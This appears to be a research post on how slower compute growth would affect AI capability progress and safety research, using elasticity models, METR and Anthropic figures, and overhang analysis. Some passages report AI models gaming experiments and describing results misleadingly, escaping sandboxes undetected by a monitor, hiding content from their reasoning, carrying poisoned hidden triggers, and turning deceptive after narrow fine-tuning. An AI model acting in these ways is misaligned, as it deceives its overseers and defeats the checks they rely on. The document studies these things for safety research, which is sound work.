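*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines the two channels in one model. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%.

Their first equation covers training runs:

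Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a model performs as though its developer had trained it with twice the compute. The second equation describes how researchers improve the methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly the speed of research responds to experiments, so for work on methods it has the same role as b. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

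Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiment compute grows quickly, the top of this fraction rises and methods improve faster. But better methods also raise the bottom of the fraction, because the easy ideas are gone. The two effects balance when A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ. From then on:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

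Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in either training compute or the quality of methods lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454%. Putting the pieces together gives:

growth rate of Y = 0.454 × (growth rate of C + (λ/β) × growth rate of E)

They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Under the formula, if both kinds of compute grow 4× a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend METR found for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, its exponential growth rate is half as high and the time horizon takes almost 14 months to double. If compute doesn't grow, progress eventually slows toward zero even though researchers keep working, because each improvement takes more experiments than the last and the number of chips stays the same.

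This version leaves out researchers' labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of 0.67 and experiment compute 0.33, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They didn't calculate what would happen if compute stopped growing entirely, but by the same formula the time horizon would still grow at about a seventh of its usual rate, as long as the company kept hiring.

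The formula holds only if the 0.454 stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute. A single slope fitted the results well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. However, the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are too few to be conclusive.

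### How the forecast has held up

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off for large models continues, delays would be longer, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

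Progress has since been much faster than the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released in 2025, or about 10× growth a year. To explain this alone, compute growth would have had to rise from 4× a year to about 16×, but no such increase occurred. If the faster pace continues, agents will reach one-month tasks in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections starts.

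The new trend may not be exact. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR handled the results. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. But the gap between 7 and 3.5 months is large, and the most likely explanation is that something besides compute growth has sped up progress.

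Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded from their equations a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on the same chips. They say the model holds only until such an acceleration begins. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 paper that covers this case, and Whitfill helped summarise the paper.

### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, includes AI that speeds up AI research. Habryka guessed that progress would fall to a quarter of its speed without hardware growth, and one of the model's developers tested this by running the model with no growth in training or experiment compute.

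| | Automated Coder arrives | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Growth stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Growth stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

The 2027 stop slows progress towards the Automated Coder by a factor of four, as Habryka guessed, while the 2029 stop slows it by less than a factor of two. The slowdown depends on how far companies have fallen behind the compute they would otherwise have had. The developer expected experiment compute to grow by about 3× a year at first, slowing to 2× a year by 2030. At those rates, a company that stopped adding compute in 2027 would have about a fifteenth of its planned compute in 2030. One that stopped in 2029 would still have about 40% of its planned compute when the Automated Coder was due.

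The developer then rebuilt the result by hand, starting with research effort, meaning the combined contribution of people and experiments:

1. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times. This is an elasticity of 0.4.
2. At that elasticity, compute growth of 2× to 3× a year raises research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.55.
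3. A hundred times as many people would raise research effort about threefold. With staff growing 1.5× to 2× a year, hiring adds a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2.
4. Taking 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort.

If compute stops growing, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate, and algorithmic progress eventually slows to 30% of its former speed. This slowdown is gradual because researchers start the freeze with the same chips and ideas that are no harder to find than the day before. Over the following years, ideas keep getting harder to find, and researchers have no additional chips to compensate. The table shows the decline, calculated by applying the second equation of Whitfill and colleagues to the developer's numbers. Nobody has published these percentages.

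| Time since compute stopped growing | Algorithmic progress compared with its former speed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% |
| 3 years | 55% |
| 5 years | 46% |
| 12 years | 34% |
| Eventually | 30% |

Progress averages about half its former speed over the first 12 years, which agrees with the developer's rough estimate. Losing larger training runs halves it again, to about a quarter.

This shortcut is less accurate for the 2029 stop, where it gives a slowdown of about 2.6 times. The full model gives a smaller slowdown, perhaps because AI does much of the coding by then and research relies less on compute growth. The model limits this effect, since a shortage of experiments keeps even unlimited coding labour from raising research effort more than 15-fold.

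Companies could also delay the effects of a freeze by moving chips from serving customers to research, but not for long. If 60% of a company's compute already goes to research, as Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic, moving the rest would raise research compute by two thirds, which is less than six months' growth at 3× a year.

In the elasticity test, b would have to be about 0.8 to match the delay from the 2027 stop and about 1.2 to match the delay from the 2029 stop. These values are higher than the 0.4 for research effort because they also include the effect of smaller training runs. In the test, a freeze does not slow progress on the first day, but training runs would stop growing immediately, and over only a year or two, that lost growth matters most.

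### When AI does the research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that cutting compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about half as fast if the human researchers stayed the same. This implies an elasticity between 0.43 and 0.5. If AI had fully automated the research, he thinks the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, which implies an elasticity of 0.78.

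The difference arises because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to run. Greenblatt gives experiments and labour an exponent of 0.5 each. With a fifth of the compute, a company with automated research can run a fifth as many experiments and a fifth as many AI researchers. Losing researchers slows progress less than the 0.5 exponent implies, because ten researchers working in parallel achieve less than one working ten times as fast. Greenblatt therefore halves labour's exponent to 0.25 when only the number of researchers changes. The two exponents then sum to 0.75, and he rounds the resulting slowdown up a little because he expects experiments to matter more once labour is plentiful.

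By Greenblatt's reasoning, each percentage point of lost compute would slow AI progress more with automated research than without it, although automated research would still be much faster in absolute terms. This differs from the common expectation that automation will free AI progress from compute.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

These elasticities don't account for methods whose value depends on the number of chips. In the MIT FutureTech experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage rose from 6-fold to 26-fold when compute increased 30-fold. If the pattern is regular, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.7.

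A trend chart would count all of the transformer's advantage as algorithmic progress, but without compute growth, the transformer would have provided a gain of only a factor of 6. Some of the past decade's algorithmic progress therefore depended on compute growth, and a compute freeze would remove more progress than the split between training runs and methods suggests.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9× a year, well below the usual estimates of 3× to 4×, although Patel and Han tested only public methods and graded models on fairly easy questions. They think model research contributed mainly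 by making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping training stable on very large clusters. Such work would lose much of its purpose if clusters stopped growing.

To get better data, researchers can test many ways of filtering text with small experiments, and Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could do this too. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones.

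### Whether AI labour is replacing compute

The best evidence that progress can speed up without faster compute growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

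Compute contributes to capability progress through research experiments as well as training runs, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives more of the credit to research compute. Tadepalli uses another of Greenblatt's formulas, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double software progress through labour alone, but only twice as much if it also doubled research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and after allowing for this he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. His argument relies on what Anthropic would sensibly do rather than on a measurement of what it did, but it shows how an acceleration that seems to come from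 AI labour could depend partly on compute.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, draws a different lesson from the same formula. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from the doubling. Methods are only one input to capability, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now, since ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If these self-reports are right, a large increase in labour has produced a modest increase in progress, as one would expect if compute for experiments were holding researchers back.

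A third reading gives AI labour almost no role. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, points to an earlier acceleration at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, when the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

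All three readings are compatible with a substantial b. A company that doubles its speed with new methods or AI assistants may still lose the same percentage of that speed when it loses compute. If b is 0.5 and the company keeps only a quarter of its chips, its speed halves whether or not it has the assistants. The delay in months is shorter with them, because less time was left before the dangerous level of capability. But faster progress lowers b only if it also makes experiments less necessary.

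Tom Davidson, who studies AI at the research group Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks Anthropic's acceleration counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. The acceleration doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and it doesn't show how much progress depends on methods that work only at new scales.

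### When software progress could sustain itself

AI labour could replace compute growth entirely if better software led to enough additional research on the same chips. The version of the Whitfill model that includes labour gives a rough test. Suppose doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. With a labour weight of 0.67 and a λ/β of 0.95, each 1% improvement in software then eventually leads to another 0.64%, which leads to another 0.41%, and so on. Each further improvement is smaller, so progress still fades when compute stops growing.

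To keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency would have to roughly triple useful research labour. That could happen if AI researchers became better as well as more numerous. Davidson reads the Anthropic data as showing that labour grew much more than he would have expected from the improvement in the models, so this may be plausible. He still thinks it "could go either way". If labour did grow that fast, slower compute growth would delay the acceleration but couldn't prevent it.

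Current AI systems can't yet do all of AI R&D. In an October 2026 test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then described the results misleadingly.

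Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still fell short of the original method. Owen and Bye take this to mean that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. They tested only one method and expect rapid improvement. The result is consistent with the acceleration at Anthropic if AI currently saves researchers time on coding and analysis while people still choose the ideas. Researchers who can prepare experiments more quickly will also want more chips to run them on.

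### The sudden improvement in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs alone would normally produce smaller and smaller improvements, so the faster fall might seem to show that new methods have made compute less important.

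OpenAI's models became far more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mainly through reinforcement learning. Loss hardly changed over that period, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. These gains didn't require larger pretraining runs, but reinforcement learning needs compute too, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold in the last two years of the period.

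In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) attributes the sudden improvement in 2026 to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its engineers could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use the larger stock of chips that had built up. If gw is right, much of the improvement came from compute that OpenAI already owned but hadn't been able to use well. Company-level data can't distinguish this explanation from a burst of AI-assisted discovery. The measurements may also be off, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

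The figures show that a limit on one stage of training would leave the other stages unrestricted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Lorica adds that companies facing a limit on pretraining would have reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Slower growth in total compute would affect both stages.

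### Plausible values for b

The estimates for research on methods are closer together than the arguments about them suggest.

| Estimate | Who does the research | Compute elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, version with labour | Humans | 0.33 |
| AI Futures Model | Mostly humans | 0.4 |
| Greenblatt | Humans | 0.43 to 0.5 |
| Greenblatt | AI | 0.78 |

The first row assumes that doubling both labour and compute would double the speed of research. The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the numbers are based on surveys and the judgment of a few people who know one another's work. Those numbers could all be wrong in the same direction.

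A reasonable range for b is about 0.3 to 0.5 while people lead the research, and about 0.75 to 1 once AI has taken over. The top of the second range applies if AI researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. Values near zero are hard to defend because researchers would have to find better methods with almost no experiments. A freeze also keeps training runs smaller than they would otherwise be, which adds to the delay, so its total effect on capability may be what a b of 0.8 or more would produce, even before full automation. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress wouldn't necessarily lower b, but it would leave much less time for a freeze to have an effect.

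Gan's 0.5 is therefore probably too low for the takeoff period, when AI would do most of the research. With Greenblatt's 0.78 in Gan's equations, freezing compute would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 45, rather than the 32 that Gan's value gives. Safety researchers whose own elasticity was 0.5 would then finish with 42% more knowledge than at full speed, whereas they gained nothing under Gan's value. But AI systems would probably also do much of the safety research by then, and they would need the same scarce chips.

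## How much safety research depends on compute, stronger models and time

AI systems doing safety research would compete for chips with those doing capability research, but scarcity wouldn't necessarily slow both equally. How much it slowed safety research would depend on a, the compute elasticity of safety research, which nobody has measured. It is harder to estimate than b because safety researchers have no agreed score, while capability researchers can check how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same score. The evidence consists of examples of how safety researchers use chips, a few company figures and one researcher's ratings of different fields.

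### What limits different kinds of safety research

Safety researchers may lack chips, strong models to study or time to think, and more of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another. In early 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. The training took very little compute, but the effect was weaker in OpenAI's smaller and older models, so the researchers needed a strong model much more than chips. Slower compute growth would delay such models but would hardly slow experiments on them.

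Other safety research takes more compute. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open models, in December 2025. To build the tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in an AI system.

Some questions also require researchers to train models from scratch. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters to find out whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to plant a hidden trigger in a larger model. About 250 documents were enough at every size, which they couldn't have learned from small models alone.

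Each of the largest models in that study took roughly 14,000 hours on one H100, by the usual rule of thumb. That is a lot for a university, but OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about half a minute. If compute growth froze, companies would still have plenty of chips for experiments of this size, and safety teams would run short only if managers refused to share them.

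One researcher rated ten areas of AI research by how much labour, rather than compute, limits progress. A score of 10 means progress depends almost entirely on labour.

| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 | Software that turns models into agents | 6.6 |
| AI control | 8.1 | Efficiency of training and inference | 5.3 |
| Interpretability | 7.9 | Training after pretraining | 4.4 |
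| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.6 | Generating and selecting data | 3.9 |
| Scalable oversight | 6.8 | Pretraining methods | 2.1 |
| Average | 8.1 | Average | 4.5 |

AI control means preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Scalable oversight means helping people check work that is too complex for them to judge unaided. Every safety area scores higher than every capability area, which suggests that a is below b. But the researcher produced the scores by skimming papers, rating each area and averaging those ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, so the scores are judgments, not measurements or elasticities.

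### What companies spend on safety

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%. Gan points out that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

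Even a small percentage of compute can be a large amount of money. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic put its compute and infrastructure costs at $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. If research took between 60% and 73% of that, safety compute cost roughly $200 million to $240 million in the quarter, or about 4% of the total. Gan's scenario uses a slightly higher share for safety, 5% of all compute.

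IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor guide to the company's overall effort. That is plausible, but research that uses few chips could still benefit from more. If Anthropic employed 400 safety researchers at a cost of $1 million each per year, which is only a guess, it would be spending about twice as much on their chips as on them. Managers wouldn't spend that much unless they thought compute sped up the work, so *a* seems unlikely to be close to zero for Anthropic's present mix of safety research.

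A pledge of compute does not guarantee that a safety team will receive it. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge in 2023 was for its Superalignment team, which it disbanded in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

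Gan also cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Outsiders can't easily check how close companies come, so some have counted publications instead. *how much of ai labs research is safety* describes one such count of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. An AI model classified each as safety work or not based on its title. This method measures what companies choose to publish and gives a short essay the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips.

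### When AI does the safety research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from company records, which Claude also classified, according to IT之家. If the trend continues, AI will soon do much of the safety research too, so even theoretical work will need chips.

Greenblatt's method for estimating b can also be used for a. Let e be the weight of experiments in safety research, from 0 for pure theory to 1 for work that consists of nothing else. Labour has the remaining weight, 1 − e. If people do the research, additional chips allow more experiments but don't add researchers:

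a = e

If AI does the research, additional chips also pay for more AI researchers. Because they work in parallel, Greenblatt halves the weight of labour:

a = e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2

On the same basis, b is 0.5 with human researchers and 0.75 with AI. The table shows what these values imply for safety knowledge at the end of takeoff, compared with the full-speed case, if compute growth freezes at the start of Gan's takeoff period. Nobody has published these figures.

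| Weight of experiments in safety research | a with human researchers | Effect of a freeze on safety knowledge | a with AI researchers | Effect of a freeze on safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0) | 0 | +76% | 0.5 | +37% |
| Half as much as in capability research (e = 0.25) | 0.25 | +34% | 0.63 | +17% |
| Same as in capability research (e = 0.5) | 0.5 | No change | 0.75 | No change |

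Automating research halves the difference between a and b, which roughly halves the gain from a freeze. Takeoff under a freeze would also last 43 months with AI researchers instead of 32 with human ones, exposing people to dangerous models for longer. If safety research relied on experiments more than capability research does, a freeze would reduce total safety knowledge whether the researchers were humans or AIs.

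The formula leaves out the people who have to check what AI researchers produce. People already struggle to keep up with what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 conversation records each week, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer. If human judgment becomes the bottleneck in safety research, extra chips will help less and *a* will be lower than the table suggests. Slower compute growth would give people more time to check the results before the next dangerous model arrived.

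### Whether AI will speed up capability research first

The researcher who rated the ten areas wanted to forecast which of them AI would speed up tenfold first. Dependence on compute was one of seven factors in the forecast. The others were the length of tasks, the need for original ideas, the available data, the quality of feedback, the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work, and companies' financial incentive to automate it. Feedback and compute had the largest weights, 2.5 each out of a total of 8.6.

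Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so the researcher expects AI to speed up most capability areas first. Software for agents scored highest and alignment theory lowest. Pretraining was the exception among the capability areas. It scored below three of the five safety areas because it depends heavily on compute.

Most of the difference comes from feedback, on which capability research averaged 7.5 and safety research 3.4. An AI system trying to make training cheaper can see at once whether it has succeeded, but one trying to make a model honest may produce a model that only appears honest. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic fits this pattern. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the estimate refers to "well specified tasks", and much of alignment research isn't well specified.

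Slower compute growth would narrow the gap. Extra labour achieves least where researchers lack chips for experiments, so a shortage should make the compute factor more important. Its weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the two averages to be equal. So although the researcher predicts that safety research will fall behind, the forecast gives some support to slowing compute growth.

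One critic thought the forecast misjudged the length of tasks. Once AI systems can do a week's work, capability researchers may have to wait a week to test each new system, unless they find a quicker test. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. Another reader noted that safety researchers can sometimes use large amounts of mediocre work, such as thousands of clumsy attempts by an AI to hide malicious code. Both points are reasons to expect earlier automation of safety research. The researcher who made the forecast spent only about a week on it and warned that the results depend on the weights used. AI might also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time.

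The researcher suggests that a company could reserve a new model for safety research for a month before capability teams use it. This would give safety researchers a stronger model, more AI labour and a head start, even if the company's stock of chips never grew.

### When safety costs most

The order of automation affects the "safety tax", which is how much a developer must invest in safety to build a system of a given capability without disaster. According to one analysis, this tax is fairly low for early human-level AI, because such systems would struggle to gather enough power to threaten humanity. It peaks when AI is mildly or moderately smarter than people, then falls as general methods for aligning smarter systems become available.

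The peak is especially dangerous because AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. The analysis gives two reasons to expect capability research to be automated earlier: it has better measures of success, and safety research may require philosophical judgment that capability research doesn't. The same unevenness could favour safety if AI became good at alignment first.

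This argument suggests that chips that arrive after AI has become useful for safety research but before the peak could do more good than the same number today. If compute growth slowed, companies would have fewer of those chips but more time before the peak. However, the analysis doesn't measure the tax, and one reader doubted that superintelligent AI would acquire good philosophical judgment unless developers made a special effort. If that reader is right, the tax might stay high.

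### How companies respond to scarce compute

A slowdown might also change how much companies want to spend on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager) summarises a 2023 model in which companies race to build a dangerous technology. Each divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Safety may become more expensive as performance improves. The price of compute affects how much of both the companies can buy.

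If the companies are identical, cheaper compute raises safety only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that safety rises relative to performance when a company increases spending on both by the same proportion. If stronger systems are much harder to make safe, companies use cheaper compute to build systems whose dangers outpace their safety work, so a higher compute price makes everyone safer.

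This resembles the elasticity test, in which scarce compute helps if it affects safety research less than capability research. But Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager derive their result from companies' choices about how much to spend on safety. Their model leaves out the main benefit that people expect from a slowdown, which is more time for safety knowledge to build up, so a higher price could help even if extra time did not.

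The results are less clear when companies differ. A company with an overwhelming advantage can afford to spend more on safety, but a small advantage may be worse than none, because companies that are slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. A compute discount for a careful company can also backfire if it leads a rival to take more risks. The discount usually helps if the rival believes there is almost no danger, since that rival would be reckless anyway. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager don't think just changing compute prices is a very promising way to improve safety. They would rather tie the price to conduct, for example with a discount for companies that pass a safety audit.

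Managers who are short of chips might also cut the safety team first. If compute were divided as it was at Anthropic in July, closing the team would give capability researchers about 6% more compute, which would speed up their work by about 3% at an elasticity of 0.5. A company that quadruples its compute every year adds about 6% in 16 days, so it has little reason to take the safety team's chips. If growth stopped, managers would be more tempted to take them, because capability research would have few other sources of extra compute.

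A cut in the safety team's share of compute could cancel the benefit of a slowdown. Suppose AI does the safety research, the work is entirely theoretical, and compute stops growing at the start of takeoff. Safety knowledge would end up 37% higher than at full speed if the safety team kept its share, but slightly lower if its share were halved. A minimum share for safety would prevent this. Leike made his complaint while compute was growing very fast, which suggests that safety teams can lose the competition for chips even without a slowdown.

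### Monitoring becomes harder as models improve

The amount of safety research that developers need may grow while they wait, because stronger models can defeat methods that worked on weaker ones. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

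Written reasoning helps a monitor only if the model needs to write it. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

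AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

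These tests show that a safety method can become less useful as models become more capable. Reading a model's reasoning takes few resources, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that other methods can't yet fully replace it. Slower capability progress would delay its loss and give researchers more time to find a substitute. But what they learn during the delay helps only if it still applies to the next models. In one of Gan's variants, lessons from weaker models carry over only partly to stronger ones, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75% to 87%.

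Monitoring also uses compute every day. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. A company that runs twice as many agents has roughly twice as many decisions to check, so monitoring may need a constant share of compute instead of a fixed amount. This makes Gan's assumption that safety depends on the share of compute more reasonable for monitoring than for research. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing could also keep its monitoring at the same level, as long as each decision didn't become harder to check.

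### Plausible values for a

While people lead the research, a is probably between about 0.1 and 0.4 for safety research as a whole. It is close to zero for theory and may be as high as b for large training experiments. Once AI does most of the research, Greenblatt's method gives values between 0.5 and 0.75 if safety research depends on experiments no more than capability research does. Human checking could lower that range.

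These ranges are mostly below those for b, which are 0.3 to 0.5 when people do the research and 0.75 to 1 when AI does. There is fairly strong evidence that automated safety research needs chips, because the AI systems doing it can't run without them. The evidence that it depends on chips less than capability research does is much weaker, since it relies on one researcher's ratings and on examples from when people did most of the research. Safety research could instead depend on chips more if the important safety questions required many large experiments on new models while capability researchers found improvements that needed few chips.

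A company could learn more by doubling the chips for a random half of its safety projects and comparing the results after several months. At Anthropic's July level of spending, this would take about 3% of its research compute. Judging the results would be the hard part, because assessors would have to estimate how much safer each project had made the company's models, and they couldn't do that by counting papers or completed tests.

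## When the slowdown happens and what follows when it ends

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but they may lose some of it if developers advance unusually fast afterward. The value of that time also depends on when the slowdown happens. Researchers may learn far more in a month with an almost dangerous model than in a month with a weak one, although the month with the stronger model also carries more risk.

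### Two models of what happens afterwards

An overhang is the room developers have to raise capability quickly once a restriction ends or someone evades it. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a company that stops making its training runs larger for a year stays a year behind where it would have been. In the other, the company jumps back to the path it would have followed without the stop, so the pause causes no lasting delay. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. He also asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was the main thing missing, and a company with enough chips could catch up quickly.

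He has several reasons to doubt that companies could catch up completely. Engineers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if the same company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, and a company that stops improving its models gets less of all these. But it seems possible to catch up partially. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's sudden pretraining improvement is right, the company applied two years of accumulated research and chips almost at once.

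An overhang does little harm while the restriction stays in force. But a cap on training could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman therefore advises designers of a cap to plan what comes after it. They could replace it with safety audits of large training runs, or raise the cap gradually.

### Halting research or halting chips

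The size of the overhang depends on what the policy limits. If a government caps training runs while companies keep buying chips, unused capacity builds up. A company that triples its stock of chips every year could make its largest run nine times as large on the day a two-year cap ended. If the stock of chips grows more slowly, developers keep using all their chips, so no overhang builds up. Stein-Perlman likewise says that making compute more expensive creates no overhang.

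Gan's equations for the takeoff period show how much this matters. Each policy in the table lasts for the first 12 months of takeoff. Only the full-speed figures and the 23.2 months have been published.

| First 12 months | Afterwards | Takeoff lasts | Time in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Full speed | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| Capability research stops, chips accumulate | Research gets its usual half of all compute | 23.2 months | 2.1 months |
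| Research continues, the stock of chips is constant | The stock grows at its old rate | 25.1 months | 4.0 months |
| Research continues, the stock of chips is constant | The stock jumps to where it would have been | 19.8 months | 2.6 months |

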